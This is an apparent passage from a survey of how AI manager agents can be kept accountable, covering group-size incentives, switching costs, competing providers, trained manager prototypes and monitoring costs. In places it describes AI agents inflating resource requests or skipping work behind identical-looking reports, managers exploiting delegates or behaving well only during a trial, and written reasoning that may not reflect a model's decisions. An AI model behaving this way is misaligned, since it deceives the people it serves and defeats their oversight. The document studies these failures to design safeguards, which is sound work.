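| Members, including the manager | Cost per member | Delegate's net saving per round | Value to the manager of keeping one member, per round | Manager's expected loss from exploiting one delegate |
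|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | −0.100 | 0.500 | 47.55 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.167 | 15.85 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 4.75 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.257 | 0.024 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.275 | 0.018 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.367 | 0.001 | 0.11 |

A delegate in a group of two would do better alone, and the manager of a group of eight gains more from exploiting a delegate than it loses, so viable groups have 3 to 7 members. Putting all 30 agents in accountable groups therefore takes 5 to 10 managers. A single manager for all 30 could offer the largest saving, but it would risk only 0.11 by taking 1.96 from any one delegate.

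Such a manager wouldn't want to exploit every delegate. Each departure raises the value of the members who remain, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use this to prove that a manager with no reason to exploit one delegate has no reason to exploit several at once. By the same arithmetic, a manager that starts with all 30 agents gains by exploiting delegates until it expects to have seven members left, including itself. Its best plan is therefore to exploit 23 delegates, lose them all, and treat the other six well.

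Agents' own incentives can push groups past a viable size. A delegate in a group of three saves 0.067 a round, but it would save 0.275 by joining a group of seven as the eighth member. Even if the new manager then exploits one of its seven delegates at random, the newcomer still saves 0.218 on average over that term. Joining benefits that agent, but it makes the group too large for the manager to have a reason not to exploit its delegates. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use simulations to test whether language-model agents stay within the size limits.

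### Detection, lock-in and leaving together

The value of α is the probability that the delegate detects the exploitation, multiplied by the probability that it then leaves. If each is 50%, α is 0.25 and the maximum group size falls from 7 to 4, so the 30 agents need at least eight managers. If α drops below about 0.12, even a group of three isn't accountable, and no viable size remains. Better monitoring catches individual abuses, and by raising α it also allows larger groups, which lowers costs for everyone.

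A delegate that detects exploitation may still stay if it is better off than it would be alone. In the worked example, an exploited delegate is never better off, because ℓ and *d* together already equal the full cost of working alone. But if giving up control cost only 0.2 a round instead of 0.6, an exploited delegate in a group of seven would still be 0.257 ahead of working alone. It might leave for a better manager, but not to work by itself. Clark and colleagues make this point about credible exit. Delegation can therefore be worth so much that the manager can safely take part of the benefit.

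Longer lock-in weakens accountability because the manager can exploit the delegate for longer and is punished later. With terms of 20 rounds instead of 5, the maximum group size falls to 3, so the 30 agents would have to form exactly ten groups of three. With terms of a single round, it rises to 16. Shorter terms are always better in this model because choosing a manager takes no time or effort. Buchanan and Tullock's point that reaching agreement takes time and effort is a reason not to choose a manager after every round.

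Mukhopadhyay and colleagues mention other possible checks, including reputation, auditing and collective exit. Collective exit could be a powerful deterrent. If all 29 delegates left a manager that exploited one of them, the manager's cost would rise from 0.033 to 1 a round, an expected loss of about 92. A chance of just over 2% that they would all leave would be enough to deter it from taking 1.96. But the other 28 delegates would each give up a saving of 0.367 a round to punish the exploitation of another. If their only alternative is to work alone, the manager has little reason to believe they would leave. The threat is much more believable if another manager is ready to take all of them.

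### When the manager can find replacements

The weakest assumption in the model may be that the manager never replaces a delegate who leaves. In a group of seven, losing a member reduces the manager's payoff by 0.024 a round, while exploiting one increases it by 0.4 a round for five rounds, so the loss must last about 84 rounds to cancel the gain. If the manager can fill the place sooner, the threat of exit restrains it much less.

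The following calculation is this reference's own and extends Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' condition. Suppose that the vacancy lasts for at least one full term, and that at the end of each term the manager fills it with probability *r*. The vacancy then survives into a second term with probability 1 − r, into a third with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Over one term it costs the manager D(m)(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ), so the total expected loss is:

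αδ^L·D(m) × (1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) × 1/(1 − (1 − r)δ^L)

The gain from exploitation is still d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). Requiring the loss to be at least as large, and cancelling what the two have in common, gives:

αδ^L·D(m) ≥ d(1 − (1 − r)δ^L)

If *r* is 0, this is the original condition. With the other numbers unchanged, even slow replacement makes a large difference:

| Chance of filling the vacancy each term | Average length of a vacancy if the interaction continues | Largest accountable size |
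|---|---|---|
| 0 | Permanent | 7 |
| 0.05 | 100 rounds | 5 |
| 0.1 | 50 rounds | 4 |
| 0.2 | 25 rounds | 3 |
| 0.5 | 10 rounds | 2 |

Delegates need a group of at least three to gain anything, so no group size is viable at *r* = 0.5. When *r* is above about 0.37, exit alone can't keep the manager of any worthwhile group accountable, even though every exploited delegate notices and leaves at the first opportunity.

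The calculation treats *r* as fixed, but *r* would depend on what newcomers know. A public record of how each manager has treated its delegates should make vacancies harder to fill. If all the managers exploit some of their delegates, however, there is a steady supply of agents looking for a new group, and each manager can fill its vacancies with agents who left the others, much as Hirschman's firms swap unhappy customers.

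### What it costs to switch

Even without a fixed term, an agent may be locked in because it would have to rebuild permissions, work history or custom instructions with a new manager. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, defines switching costs as arising whenever a customer has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it with another. His examples include the trouble of moving a bank account, the time spent learning a new software package, and the free flights that an airline's regular customers would lose.

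Switching costs allow a manager to take a little from the agents it manages without losing them. With δ = 0.99, an agent can expect about 100 more rounds. If moving to an otherwise equally good manager would lower its total payoff by 2, it has no reason to leave a manager that takes less than about 0.02 a round. Better monitoring wouldn't help, because the agent may know exactly what the manager is taking and still be better off staying.

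Competition could in principle make up for this before the agent commits. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of this research, describes firms using low introductory prices to compete for the power that lock-in will later give them. In the simplest models that Klemperer describes, early discounts exactly offset later high prices, so switching costs don't change what customers pay overall. A new delegate could likewise receive priority on the cluster for a month and worse treatment afterwards.

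Most models, however, predict higher profits for sellers and a worse outcome overall, partly because each firm concentrates on its existing customers and competes less hard for its rivals' customers. Customers also respond less to a low price today when they expect the price to rise later. Klemperer found little convincing evidence from real markets on whether switching costs raise profits, though the few laboratory experiments suggested that they do. Even if early bargains fully compensate buyers for later high prices, they can distort choices. A buyer may pick an expensive printer because it sells below cost and then use it too little because the ink is overpriced.

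Size matters here too, but for a different reason than in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' model. If sellers must charge old and new customers the same price, a seller with many existing customers gains more from a high price and less from attracting new customers. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect. It tends to shrink large sellers, because their high prices let new firms win customers who aren't yet tied to anyone. A manager that shares a fixed cost among its members tends to grow instead, because each new member lowers the cost per member and makes the group more attractive to the next.

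That pull towards large groups resembles a network effect in economics, where a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. It makes a bad manager harder to replace, because a better one with few members may be a poor choice until others join. In the worked example, an honest new manager needs two delegates to join together, because a delegate that joined alone would be worse off than if it worked independently. Klemperer points out that if everyone expects a firm to keep its customers, people may keep choosing it even though it never offers high quality or a low price.

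Sellers can also create switching costs on purpose. Gillette repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other companies' blades wouldn't fit, and an AI manager could similarly keep each agent's records in a format that no rival can read. Klemperer recommends that policymakers cautiously favour compatibility. For AI managers, that would mean letting departing agents take their records and permissions with them.

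### Competition among imperfectly aligned providers

In the models so far, competition has worked through the threat of losing members. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that it can also work through differences between providers' biases. In their model, a user must make a decision, and several AI providers have information that would help. None has exactly the same goals as the user. Each provider commits to a way of answering, and the user then learns what to expect from each.

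Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's goals include patients' recovery but also favour its sponsor's drug. If all the relevant companies have a system on the market, the biases cancel out, and the average of the systems' interests matches the doctor's.

The general condition, which Collina and colleagues call *market alignment*, is that some weighted average of the providers' interests matches the user's. More exactly, there must be non-negative weights that add up to 1 and a constant such that, for every action and every state of the world, the weighted sum of the providers' payoffs plus the constant is within ε of the user's payoff. Nobody needs to find the weights for the condition to hold.

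In one version of the model, the user tests all the providers and picks the best one. Collina and colleagues prove that in any Nash equilibrium the user then gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned provider would give. Suppose the user were doing worse than that. Any provider could then get picked by behaving exactly as an aligned one would. In equilibrium no provider gains by doing this, so the aligned outcome gives none of them higher utility than the present one, and it doesn't raise any weighted average of their utilities either. But one such average matches the user's utility to within ε on each of the two outcomes, so the aligned outcome can't be better for the user by more than 2ε.

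The user can also consult all the providers for every decision. The same guarantee then holds if a perfectly aligned provider could tell the user enough to identify the best action.

The guarantee is weaker when no system on the market has a reason to favour one of the options. Suppose two systems each value their sponsor's drug at 0.2 more than the doctor does. If those are the only two drugs, an equal average of the systems' payoffs is always 0.1 above the doctor's, and subtracting a constant corrects this exactly. If there is also a generic drug with no sponsor, the average is still 0.1 too high for the two branded drugs but correct for the generic, so the best constant leaves an error of 0.05. The doctor may then lose up to 0.1.

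Collina and colleagues tested how easily a market might meet the condition. They had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for the user, and under 100 rewordings of it, which stood in for imperfectly aligned providers. The best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single provider. When they used real people's average film ratings as the target, the reduction was about 71%, although an unweighted average did worse than the best single provider. These results suggest that a varied market can come much closer to the user's interests than any one provider does. But the tests measured average error, while the condition's ε is the largest error in any case.

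They also computed equilibria for small simulated markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts and usually better. In most cases, adding a second provider significantly improved the user's outcome.

The result applies less well to the managers in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' model. Collina and colleagues' providers care about what the user does, whether or not the user picked them, whereas a self-interested manager gains only from exploiting its own delegates. Delegates lose from exploitation but no manager does, so every weighted average of the managers' interests still favours it. The smallest possible ε is then more than half of *d*, so a guarantee of 2ε allows the delegate to lose everything that the manager could take. Rival managers might still compete by promising to exploit less, but only if delegates can detect exploitation and leave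 without losing much, and managers can't easily replace them.

Shared biases cause trouble for the same reason. Independent mistakes by a hundred providers tend to average out, but if all the providers err in the same direction, adding more won't help. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues warn that formally independent managers may behave alike if they run on similar language models.

Collina and colleagues describe their analysis as "highly stylized". They assume that the user interprets the providers' reports correctly and works out the best response, that the providers reach an equilibrium that may be very hard to compute, and that the providers can't change their behaviour after the user has chosen. The last assumption reasonably describes a language model with fixed weights that remembers little between conversations, but they expect it to fit less well as agents keep more memory and adapt over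 time. An adaptive manager could behave well during the trial period and exploit its delegates afterwards.

The model also has one user, or many who want the same thing. Collina and colleagues suggest that the same providers might serve users with different aims, because each user could use them differently. That could help doctors who treat different patients, since each makes a separate decision. It would help Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa less, because they would still have to agree on one plan for the cluster even if each found a perfectly aligned adviser.

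## Designing and monitoring a manager: analyses and trained prototypes

Most of the models so far take as given what a manager knows about its agents and how likely the agents are to notice if it exploits them. But anyone who builds a manager has to give it a way to get good work from agents with their own aims, and give the agents that delegated to it a way to monitor it. All the trained prototypes described here address the manager's problem, while the work on monitoring consists of analyses and design proposals.

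### Learning what workers can do and what they want

*M3RL* (Shu and Tian, 2018) trains a manager for workers whose skills and preferences it can't see. The manager learns through reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually shifting towards those that earn more reward. It offers each worker a contract with a goal and a bonus for reaching it. If the worker succeeds, the manager gains the value of the goal and pays the bonus.

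In one test, four workers collect resources of four types in a simple grid world. Each item collected under contract is worth 3 to the manager, which can offer a bonus of 1 or 2. A worker values its favourite type at 1 and the others at 0. If the manager wants the worker's favourite type, a bonus of 1 is enough, and the manager keeps 2. If it wants another type, a bonus of 1 only matches the value of the worker's favourite, so the safe offer is 2 and the manager keeps 1. A manager that doesn't know the worker's preferences will sometimes pay too much and sometimes offer too little.

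The manager also has to find out what each worker can do. Workers choose whichever goal gives them the most, counting the bonus, without considering whether they can reach it, so a worker may accept a contract to dig up something it can't dig. The manager doesn't pay when a worker fails, but it loses time.

To learn about a worker, the manager starts with a performance history. For each combination of goal, bonus and length of time, it keeps a running estimate of how often the worker succeeds. When a contract ends, the manager multiplies the old estimate by 0.9 and adds 0.1 if the worker reached the goal. A new worker's estimates start at zero, so a worker that never fails needs seven successes for an estimate to pass 50%.

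A neural network that Shu and Tian call the "mind tracker" then combines this history with what the worker has done in the current episode. During training, the network also predicts the worker's next action, which teaches it to recognise what the worker is trying to do. Another network combines the information on all the workers and chooses a goal and a bonus for each.

The manager can't learn about a worker's skills if it never gives the worker a chance to use them. Shu and Tian therefore had the manager assign each worker a random goal with 10% probability and keep that goal for the whole episode. Conventional random exploration would have kept changing the goal before the worker could achieve it.

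The trained manager earned nearly as much as one that knew every worker's true skills and preferences. It adapted quickly when Shu and Tian replaced three-quarters of the team every 2,000 episodes, and it coped when about a fifth of the workers' actions were random. In a harder test, eight workers had to craft intermediate items that were worth nothing in themselves, and the manager hardly learned without the action predictions.

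The best contract length depended on the task. Short contracts worked better for collecting resources, but crafting needed longer ones because a worker takes time to show what it can do. Shorter terms are always better in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' model, but Shu and Tian's result suggests a reason for some lock-in, at least while the parties are still learning about each other.

Most of the workers in these tests followed fixed rules, so they never learned that turning down a low bonus might bring a higher one later. The manager maximises its own net gain, and the set-up guarantees that it pays what it promised. It can use the same knowledge to match workers to jobs and to identify the least each worker will accept.

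### Computing the smallest sufficient payment

Shu and Tian's manager learns by trial and error which bonus to choose from a short list. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) combines learning with a calculation of the smallest payment that makes an action worthwhile for the agent. Its manager sees the result of an agent's work, but not what the agent did.

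In the paper's running example, an agent can work carefully, at a cost of 0.8, or carelessly, at no cost. Careful work gives a good result 90% of the time and careless work 10% of the time. A good result is worth about 1.56 to the manager. If the manager pays *b* for a good result and nothing for a bad one, the agent expects 0.9*b* − 0.8 from careful work and 0.1*b* from careless work. Careful work becomes the better choice once *b* reaches 1.

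At that payment the manager expects to keep 0.5, compared with about 0.16 if it pays nothing. The agent expects 0.1 after its costs. A manager that could see the agent's effort would pay 0.8 for careful work and keep the agent's 0.1 for itself.

In a longer task, what the agent does now also affects what it can earn later. Training therefore alternates between the two sides. With the manager's payment plan held fixed, the agent learns Q(a), the long-run value to it of each action *a*, leaving out the immediate payment. With the agent's behaviour held fixed, the manager learns which action *a\** is most worth bringing about. It then finds the lowest expected payment for which, against every alternative *a*:

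expected payment after *a\** + Q(*a\**) ≥ expected payment after *a* + Q(*a*)

Payments can't be negative, so the manager can't impose fines. Ivanov and colleagues prove that, with exact optimisation, this process reaches an equilibrium in which neither side relies on empty threats in at most T + 1 rounds for a task of T steps.

Ruling out empty threats lowers the manager's expected total. If the careful-work example runs for two steps, the manager expects 0.5 from each, or 1 in total. If it could threaten to offer no payment in the second step after a bad result in the first, the agent would have a further 0.1 at stake. A first payment of 0.9 would then be enough, and the manager's expected total would rise to about 1.06. But carrying out the threat after a bad result would leave the manager about 0.34 worse off, so the agent has no reason to believe it. A mediator could make the same threat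 credibly because it is bound by a published rule.

Ivanov and colleagues also tested their method on a social dilemma called the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. A coin is worth 1 to the agent of its own colour and 0.2 to the other, so an agent gains by taking the other's coin, but the pair earns 0.8 less than if the other had collected it. The manager recommends an action to each agent and sets payments meant to make following the recommendation the agent's best choice, whatever the other agent does.

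The trained manager achieved the same total as two fully cooperative agents, and its payments came to just over 30% of that total. New agents that learned from scratch under these payments followed the recommendations in about 80% to 90% of states, and the total hardly changed. Handing out the same budget as a fixed share of the agents' earnings was much less effective, because it overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others.

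This manager had some large advantages, since it could see every action, its objective covered only the agents' total and the size of its payments, and the money came from outside. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's bargaining example, a promised bonus cost nothing because the manager never had to pay it. Here the manager pays throughout, so someone has to fund it. A manager for Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa might have to give priority on later nights as the reward, which would leave less for others.

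### Passing work down a chain

By 2026, researchers were training managers for language models as well as for simulated agents on a grid. In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) trained a coordinator to decide which of three models should answer school maths questions. An expensive model could answer a question or pass it to a smaller one, which could answer it or pass it to the smallest. Each handoff added 5% to the cost of the answer.

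The coordinator learned to rely mainly on the middle model. It spent $0.033 on a batch of 32 questions, compared with $0.063 for sending everything to the top model, and it got 98.2% right instead of 97.1%. Each question allowed three attempts, so the option to switch models after a wrong answer may have improved its accuracy.

In a second version, any model could pass a question to any other, and several could answer at once. This version cost $0.043 a batch and got 96.1% of the questions right, while the chain version cost $0.024 and got 98.6% right on the same questions. In both versions, a single coordinator chose every move and was trained for 1,000 episodes, but it had only three routes to learn about in the chain, compared with 189 combinations in the freer version. The chain's better results may therefore be due as much to having fewer options as to its hierarchy.

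The models also shared one goal, so the coordinator never had to give workers an incentive to cooperate. It didn't have to spend resources checking their answers either, because stored grades showed which ones were correct.

Lu and colleagues ran a separate experiment on agents with differing interests. Two agents took turns choosing whether to spend 1 to give the other 100. When each learned only from its own rewards, neither helped and both ended with nothing. When they could buy each other's help with an internal currency, they helped every time, and each earned 990 over 20 turns. No one was in charge, but the rules obliged an agent to help once it had accepted payment, and in a real system someone would have to enforce that obligation.

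### Hidden information and hidden action

Outside such experiments, a manager can rarely count on perfect marking. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that designers should borrow from the economics of delegation, which studies what happens when the party doing a task knows more than the party that assigned it and wants something different.

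*Hidden information* is something an agent knows before it gets the task. Suppose Nadia's agent knows that 50 million tokens would be enough for its 40 tests, but asks the manager for 72 million. *Hidden action* is something an agent does after it gets the task that the manager can't see. Viktor's agent might agree to run each experiment in full, skip the repeat measurements, and send the manager a summary that looks the same either way. Economists call the first problem adverse selection and the second moral hazard, and both cause agency loss. The inflated request from Nadia's agent leaves the manager room for five of Viktor's experiments instead of nine, a loss of four.

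How common such behaviour will be depends partly on whether AI agents have aims that nobody gave them. Rauba and colleagues cite tests in which language models pursued goals of their own. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though poorly specified objectives can have similar effects. The disagreement matters less when agents answer to different people, since Nadia's agent could inflate its request simply to do its best for her.

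Rauba and colleagues give several reasons why a manager can't monitor everything. Each agent works from its own instructions and tools, and its written reasoning may not match how it reached a decision. A language-model manager can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose track of details in long inputs. Monitoring by a human overseer becomes impractical when it takes longer than the task itself.

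They add that if observation took no effort, there would be little reason to delegate. That is true when the aim of delegating is to save effort, but not when it is to settle a conflict. The four researchers would still need some way to divide the tokens even if all of them could see everything.

### When the manager knows more than the agents

Rauba and colleagues are mainly concerned with what workers hide from a supervisor. On the compute night, though, the manager may have the larger information advantage, because it reads all four requests while each agent may see only its own request and what happened to its own jobs. If the manager cancels Omar's checks, Omar's agent can't tell whether other jobs were more urgent (hidden information) or whether the manager tried to fit some checks in (hidden action).

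The tools that help a manager monitor its workers don't transfer easily to agents monitoring their manager. Shu and Tian's manager can compare a worker with other workers and with a long record of past contracts, but an agent with only one manager has nothing to compare it with. Agents could pool their records, but a pattern such as Nadia always coming first might mean that the manager favours her or that she usually has the tightest deadlines.

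Payment by results also works differently when the researchers pay the manager. If Omar pays it whenever his checks finish, he gives it a reason to favour him. If all four researchers pay according to the night's total output, the manager has a reason to run the cluster well but not to treat each of them fairly.

Checking also benefits everyone, but one agent may have to bear the whole burden. Suppose an audit reduces the payoff of the delegate who runs it by 2 but saves each of six delegates a loss of 1. The group would gain 4, but no delegate would run the audit alone. The delegates need to agree in advance to share the burden, which brings back some of the bargaining that the manager was supposed to replace.

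A public log would make checking easier, but the cluster's log records only who cancelled a job. The agents would also need to see the requests the manager received to judge its reasons, and Nadia may not want others to read about her launch. Tomašev and colleagues suggest *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic method for showing that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. This suits a mediator with a published rule. For a language model that uses its judgement, a proof could show that the right program ran, but not that its decision was fair. Punishment raises a similar problem, since agents may not know whom a manager has punished or why.

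### Limits on what a manager may do

Limits on authority can reduce the harm a manager does even if nobody detects it. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose matching authority to the task, based mainly on how serious a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and how easy the result is to check. An agent could have standing permission for routine, reversible work. For riskier work, it would get permission only for as long as the task lasts, and sometimes only after a person had approved.

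On the compute cluster, delaying a job that hasn't started is reversible, but cancelling a running job destroys its progress. The proposal would let the manager rearrange the queue freely but require it to ask before cancelling. However, the best plan cancels 47 of the 92 jobs almost immediately. If the manager waits half an hour for approval, those jobs use about 6.3 million tokens in the meantime, and the manager has to drop one of Viktor's five experiments. The researchers could avoid the delay by approving a fixed number of cancellations before the night begins.

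A manager may also hand part of its work to another agent. Tomašev and colleagues would let it pass on only the permissions that part requires. For example, an agent that charts token use needs to read the dashboard but not to cancel jobs. A separate rule would govern which permissions the manager can pass on, because an agent can be good at a task without being a good judge of whom to trust with it. If monitoring detected suspicious behaviour, the system would withdraw permissions from every agent down the chain.

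They recommend delegating only work that someone can verify, and splitting a task until each part can be verified. The delegator might check the result directly, use an independent auditor, require a cryptographic proof, or ask several agents to judge it and reward those in the majority. Majority judgement is less reliable if the judges run on similar models and make the same mistakes. Splitting a task also doesn't make every decision easy to check, since someone could easily confirm that each of Nadia's tests finished but not that the tests deserved 72% of the budget.

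Accountability becomes harder to maintain as delegation chains grow. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, A may have no agreement with C and no way to observe it. Tomašev and colleagues would make B responsible for C's work. B checks that work and sends A a signed record, and A checks both B's own work and how well B checked C's. In long chains they would add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. Because software can't pay damages itself, they also propose requiring each agent to put up a deposit, which it loses if it breaks the agreement.

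Withdrawing a manager's authority is different from switching it off. Ferreira (2026) points out in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that different parties may hold the two powers, as when a vendor runs an agent on a customer's behalf. Omar might be able to withdraw the manager's authority over his jobs, while only the cluster's operator can stop the program.

*Span of control* is the number of workers that one manager can handle effectively. Tomašev and colleagues expect it to depend on the task, the abilities of everyone involved, and how much reliability matters compared with cost. A central manager can become a bottleneck, and if it fails, everything under it may fail too. Span of control is limited by the manager's capacity, whereas the limit in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' model comes from incentives.

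Too large a gap in authority can also silence useful objections, even when nobody has forbidden them. Aviation researchers call this gap the *authority gradient*. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a worker in an AI system may carry out a bad instruction because its training made it too agreeable.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* sets out a design, not an experiment. The prototypes described earlier test some of its elements, but only in part:

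| Design element | Evidence from the prototypes |
|---|---|
| Matching tasks to agents by their record | Shu and Tian's manager did this in grid worlds and came close to one with perfect knowledge of its workers |
| Limits on who can pass work to whom | Lu and colleagues' fixed chain was cheaper and more accurate than free passing, but also easier to learn |
| Span of control | Shu and Tian's manager earned more with extra workers up to a plateau, which a limited supply of resources may explain |
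| Verification | The prototypes assume that the manager can tell whether work succeeded |
| Limits on permissions passed on; accountability along a chain | Not part of these prototypes |

### What it costs to employ a supervisor

In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) models the cost of monitoring a team of identical worker agents when the designer can't see how hard each one works. The designer sees only a noisy measure of the team's total output, and pays each worker a fixed amount plus a bonus that depends on the measure. The noise makes the bonus unpredictable. Ray assumes that the agents dislike this, so the designer has to pay them extra to accept it. The problem gets worse as the team grows.

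A supervisor can make the measure more precise. Spending *m* units of effort, at a cost of *k* each, divides the variance of the noise by *m*. The designer can't see this effort either, so the supervisor also gets a bonus tied to the team's measured output. Alchian and Demsetz motivated their monitor by letting it keep whatever was left after paying the team, whereas Ray's supervisor makes the effort because a more precise measure makes its own pay more predictable.

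For a team of *n* workers, the best bonus per unit of measured output for each worker is:

b = q − 2cσ√(rkG(n)/n)

Here *q* is the value of a unit of output, *c* reflects the cost of a worker's effort, *r* measures the agents' dislike of risk, and σ²G(n) is the variance of the noise without a supervisor. The designer's net gain is nb²/(2c).

To put numbers into these formulas, let *q* be 10, *c* be 1, G(n) be n² and rσ² be 1/16. Without a supervisor, the best team has four workers and the designer gains 100. With one, the result depends on what monitoring costs:

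| Cost per unit of monitoring | Best team size | Designer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 250 |
| 10 | 10 | 125 |
| 12.5 | 8 | 100 |
| 20 | 5 | 62.5 |

The supervisor is worth its cost only if it makes a much larger team worthwhile, in this case one more than twice as large. At a cost of 10 per unit, ten workers produce output worth 500. Their effort costs 125, and compensating them for risk costs another 125. The supervisor also costs 125, half for monitoring and half to compensate it for the risk in its own pay. That leaves 125 for the designer.

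If the designer could see the supervisor's effort and require the best amount, it would earn about 73 more with the same team and worker bonuses. That difference is more than half of what the designer earns when it can't see the effort.

Some of Ray's results are less intuitive. When measurement gets noisier, the best response is a smaller team with less monitoring. Because noise in this model grows as a fixed power of team size, the workers' bonus rate stays the same while the supervisor's falls. If the team can't change size, a supervisor is most useful when measurement is moderately noisy, because an automatic measure is good enough when there is little noise and motivating the supervisor costs too much when there is a lot.

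All this depends on the agents' dislike of unpredictable pay. If *r* were zero, the supervisor would have no reason to monitor, and the designer would not need it to. Ray suggests that an AI agent might avoid risk because a run of low pay could use up its budget and shut it down. This could be true of an agent that buys its own computing, but it is less plausible for one whose owner pays for the computing.

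The model also leaves out favouritism. Ray's supervisor decides only how carefully to measure the team's output and can't adjust the measure to favour one worker. We can therefore learn little from the result about what it would cost Omar to find out whether the manager prefers Nadia.

### When monitoring uses up the savings

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' example with 30 agents gives a rough idea of how much monitoring a biased manager is worth. Better monitoring raises α, the chance that an exploited delegate notices and leaves, and so allows larger groups. Using the same numbers as before, with terms of five rounds:

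| Value of α needed (approximate) | Largest accountable group | Each delegate's saving per round, before monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3 | 0.067 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.150 |
| 0.41 | 5 | 0.200 |
| 0.62 | 6 | 0.233 |
| 0.87 | 7 | 0.257 |

If the delegates pay for audits that raise α from 0.25 to 0.87, each saves an extra 0.107 a round, so the audits are worthwhile only if they cost each delegate less than that. The first improvements are the most valuable. Raising α from 0.12 to 0.25 saves each delegate 0.083 a round, while raising it from 0.62 to 0.87, an increase nearly twice as large, saves only 0.024. Delegates may therefore do best with fairly good monitoring and a group somewhat below the maximum size.

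If α would be too low for even a group of three without monitoring, effective audits are worth up to the whole saving from having a manager. If they cost more, the delegates should do without one. Tomašev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about short, predictable, low-stakes tasks, for which negotiating, writing a contract and verifying the result can cost more than the task is worth.

The drawbacks of a check also depend on its timing. On the compute night, reviewing the manager's plan before it takes effect uses up tokens, just as waiting for approval does. Reading the log the next morning delays nothing, but it can't bring back a cancelled job. Late checks can protect the agents only if the manager expects to need those agents again, or if someone can penalize it for what it did.

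## Laboratory experiments with groups of people

A manager that treats its group badly may face a penalty if the group can vote it out before the next decision. Economists have tested elections, volunteering and migration between groups in experiments where people play for real money. Unlike the players in most of the formal models, these participants can be generous, spiteful or confused. Researchers who study AI agents also draw on these experiments, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite several as precedents for their own simulations.

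### Electing a manager

In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011) put 216 people into groups of nine. In every round, each member received 100 tokens, worth 50 cents, and divided them between a private account and a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.35 and shared it equally, so each token in it earned 0.15 for every member. If all nine contributed everything, each would end the round with 135 tokens, but a member who kept everything while the other eight contributed everything would end with 220.

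In the first five rounds, members of all the groups chose their own contributions, which fell on average from about 45% of the tokens to about 15%. For the next 15 rounds or more, 16 of the 24 groups elected one member as manager at the start of each round to set all nine contributions. The manager could choose a different amount for each person, and nobody could appeal. Voters could see each member's average contribution from the first five rounds.

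By round 20, members of groups with no manager were contributing about 1%. Letting people chat for up to 90 seconds before each round helped at first, but without a manager contributions still fell to about 13%. In groups with an elected manager the average stayed above 85%, with or without chat. Three kinds of decision made up most of what the managers did:

| Manager's decision | Manager gets | Others get | Share of decisions | Manager re-elected next round |
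|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes everything | 135 | 135 | 72.8% | 93.3% |
| Everyone except the manager contributes | 220 | 120 | 6.9% | 30% |
| Only four members contribute | 160 | Four get 160, four get 60 | 3.4% | 60% |

When only the manager is selfish, the others still get 120 each, more than the 100 they would get if nobody contributed. A selfish majority leaves the four who contribute with only 60 each. This was the most common outcome in one group. Its manager proposed the scheme in the chat, pointing out that the vote would always be five to four, and four others agreed. The coalition broke down for a while after the manager, angry that one ally had withheld a vote, made that ally contribute.

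The payoffs don't support the explanation that managers behaved well because they feared losing the next election. An honest manager earns 135 tokens, the same as everyone else, and so loses no income by being replaced by another honest manager. A manager who free-rides for one round gains 85 tokens, or about 43 cents, and can then return to being an ordinary member. The main risk is that the next manager will retaliate.

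Elections worked mostly by selecting managers who would make everyone contribute fully. In the first election, 10 of the 16 groups chose the member who had contributed most. Managers who had been their group's lowest contributors made everyone contribute fully in 17% of their decisions, compared with 78% for the highest contributors and 85% for those in between. The two groups with the worst results had both first elected their lowest contributor.

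This experiment compares an elected manager with people deciding separately. It doesn't include a group that votes directly on what everyone must contribute, which would be a fully collective decision. Hamman, Weber and Woon cite an earlier experiment with direct votes on how to use a shared resource, in which 42% of the adopted proposals favoured a bare majority. The rules were different, so the contrast with 3.4% is only suggestive, but the earlier result gives no reason to assume that a direct vote would have been fairer.

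### Volunteering to have a manager

In a second experiment, with 12 more groups, members chose in each round whether to have a manager. Those who opted in elected a manager from among themselves to set their contributions. The others set their own contributions and still received an equal share of the pot. In any single round, a selfish member does best by staying out and contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

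Groups contributed 11% of their tokens without chat and 60% with it. With chat, everyone contributed fully in most rounds in three of the six groups. These groups used the chat to agree that the manager would contribute all of everyone's tokens if all nine members opted in, and nothing if anyone stayed out.

This is the rule that a mediator follows in Tewolde and colleagues' theorem, and these groups arrived at it on their own. If the other eight members have opted in, a member gets 135 by joining and 100 by staying out. In one group only five members joined, and the manager set all their contributions to zero, explaining that too many people had quit. Unlike a mediator, the manager was not bound to carry out this threat.

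Successful groups did most of their relevant talking in the early rounds and had little to discuss once the arrangement worked. In the groups that failed, members were still trying to persuade the holdouts at the end. Agreeing on a rule therefore seems to take only a modest, one-time effort when it succeeds, but half of the groups that could chat never agreed.

### When the people affected have no vote

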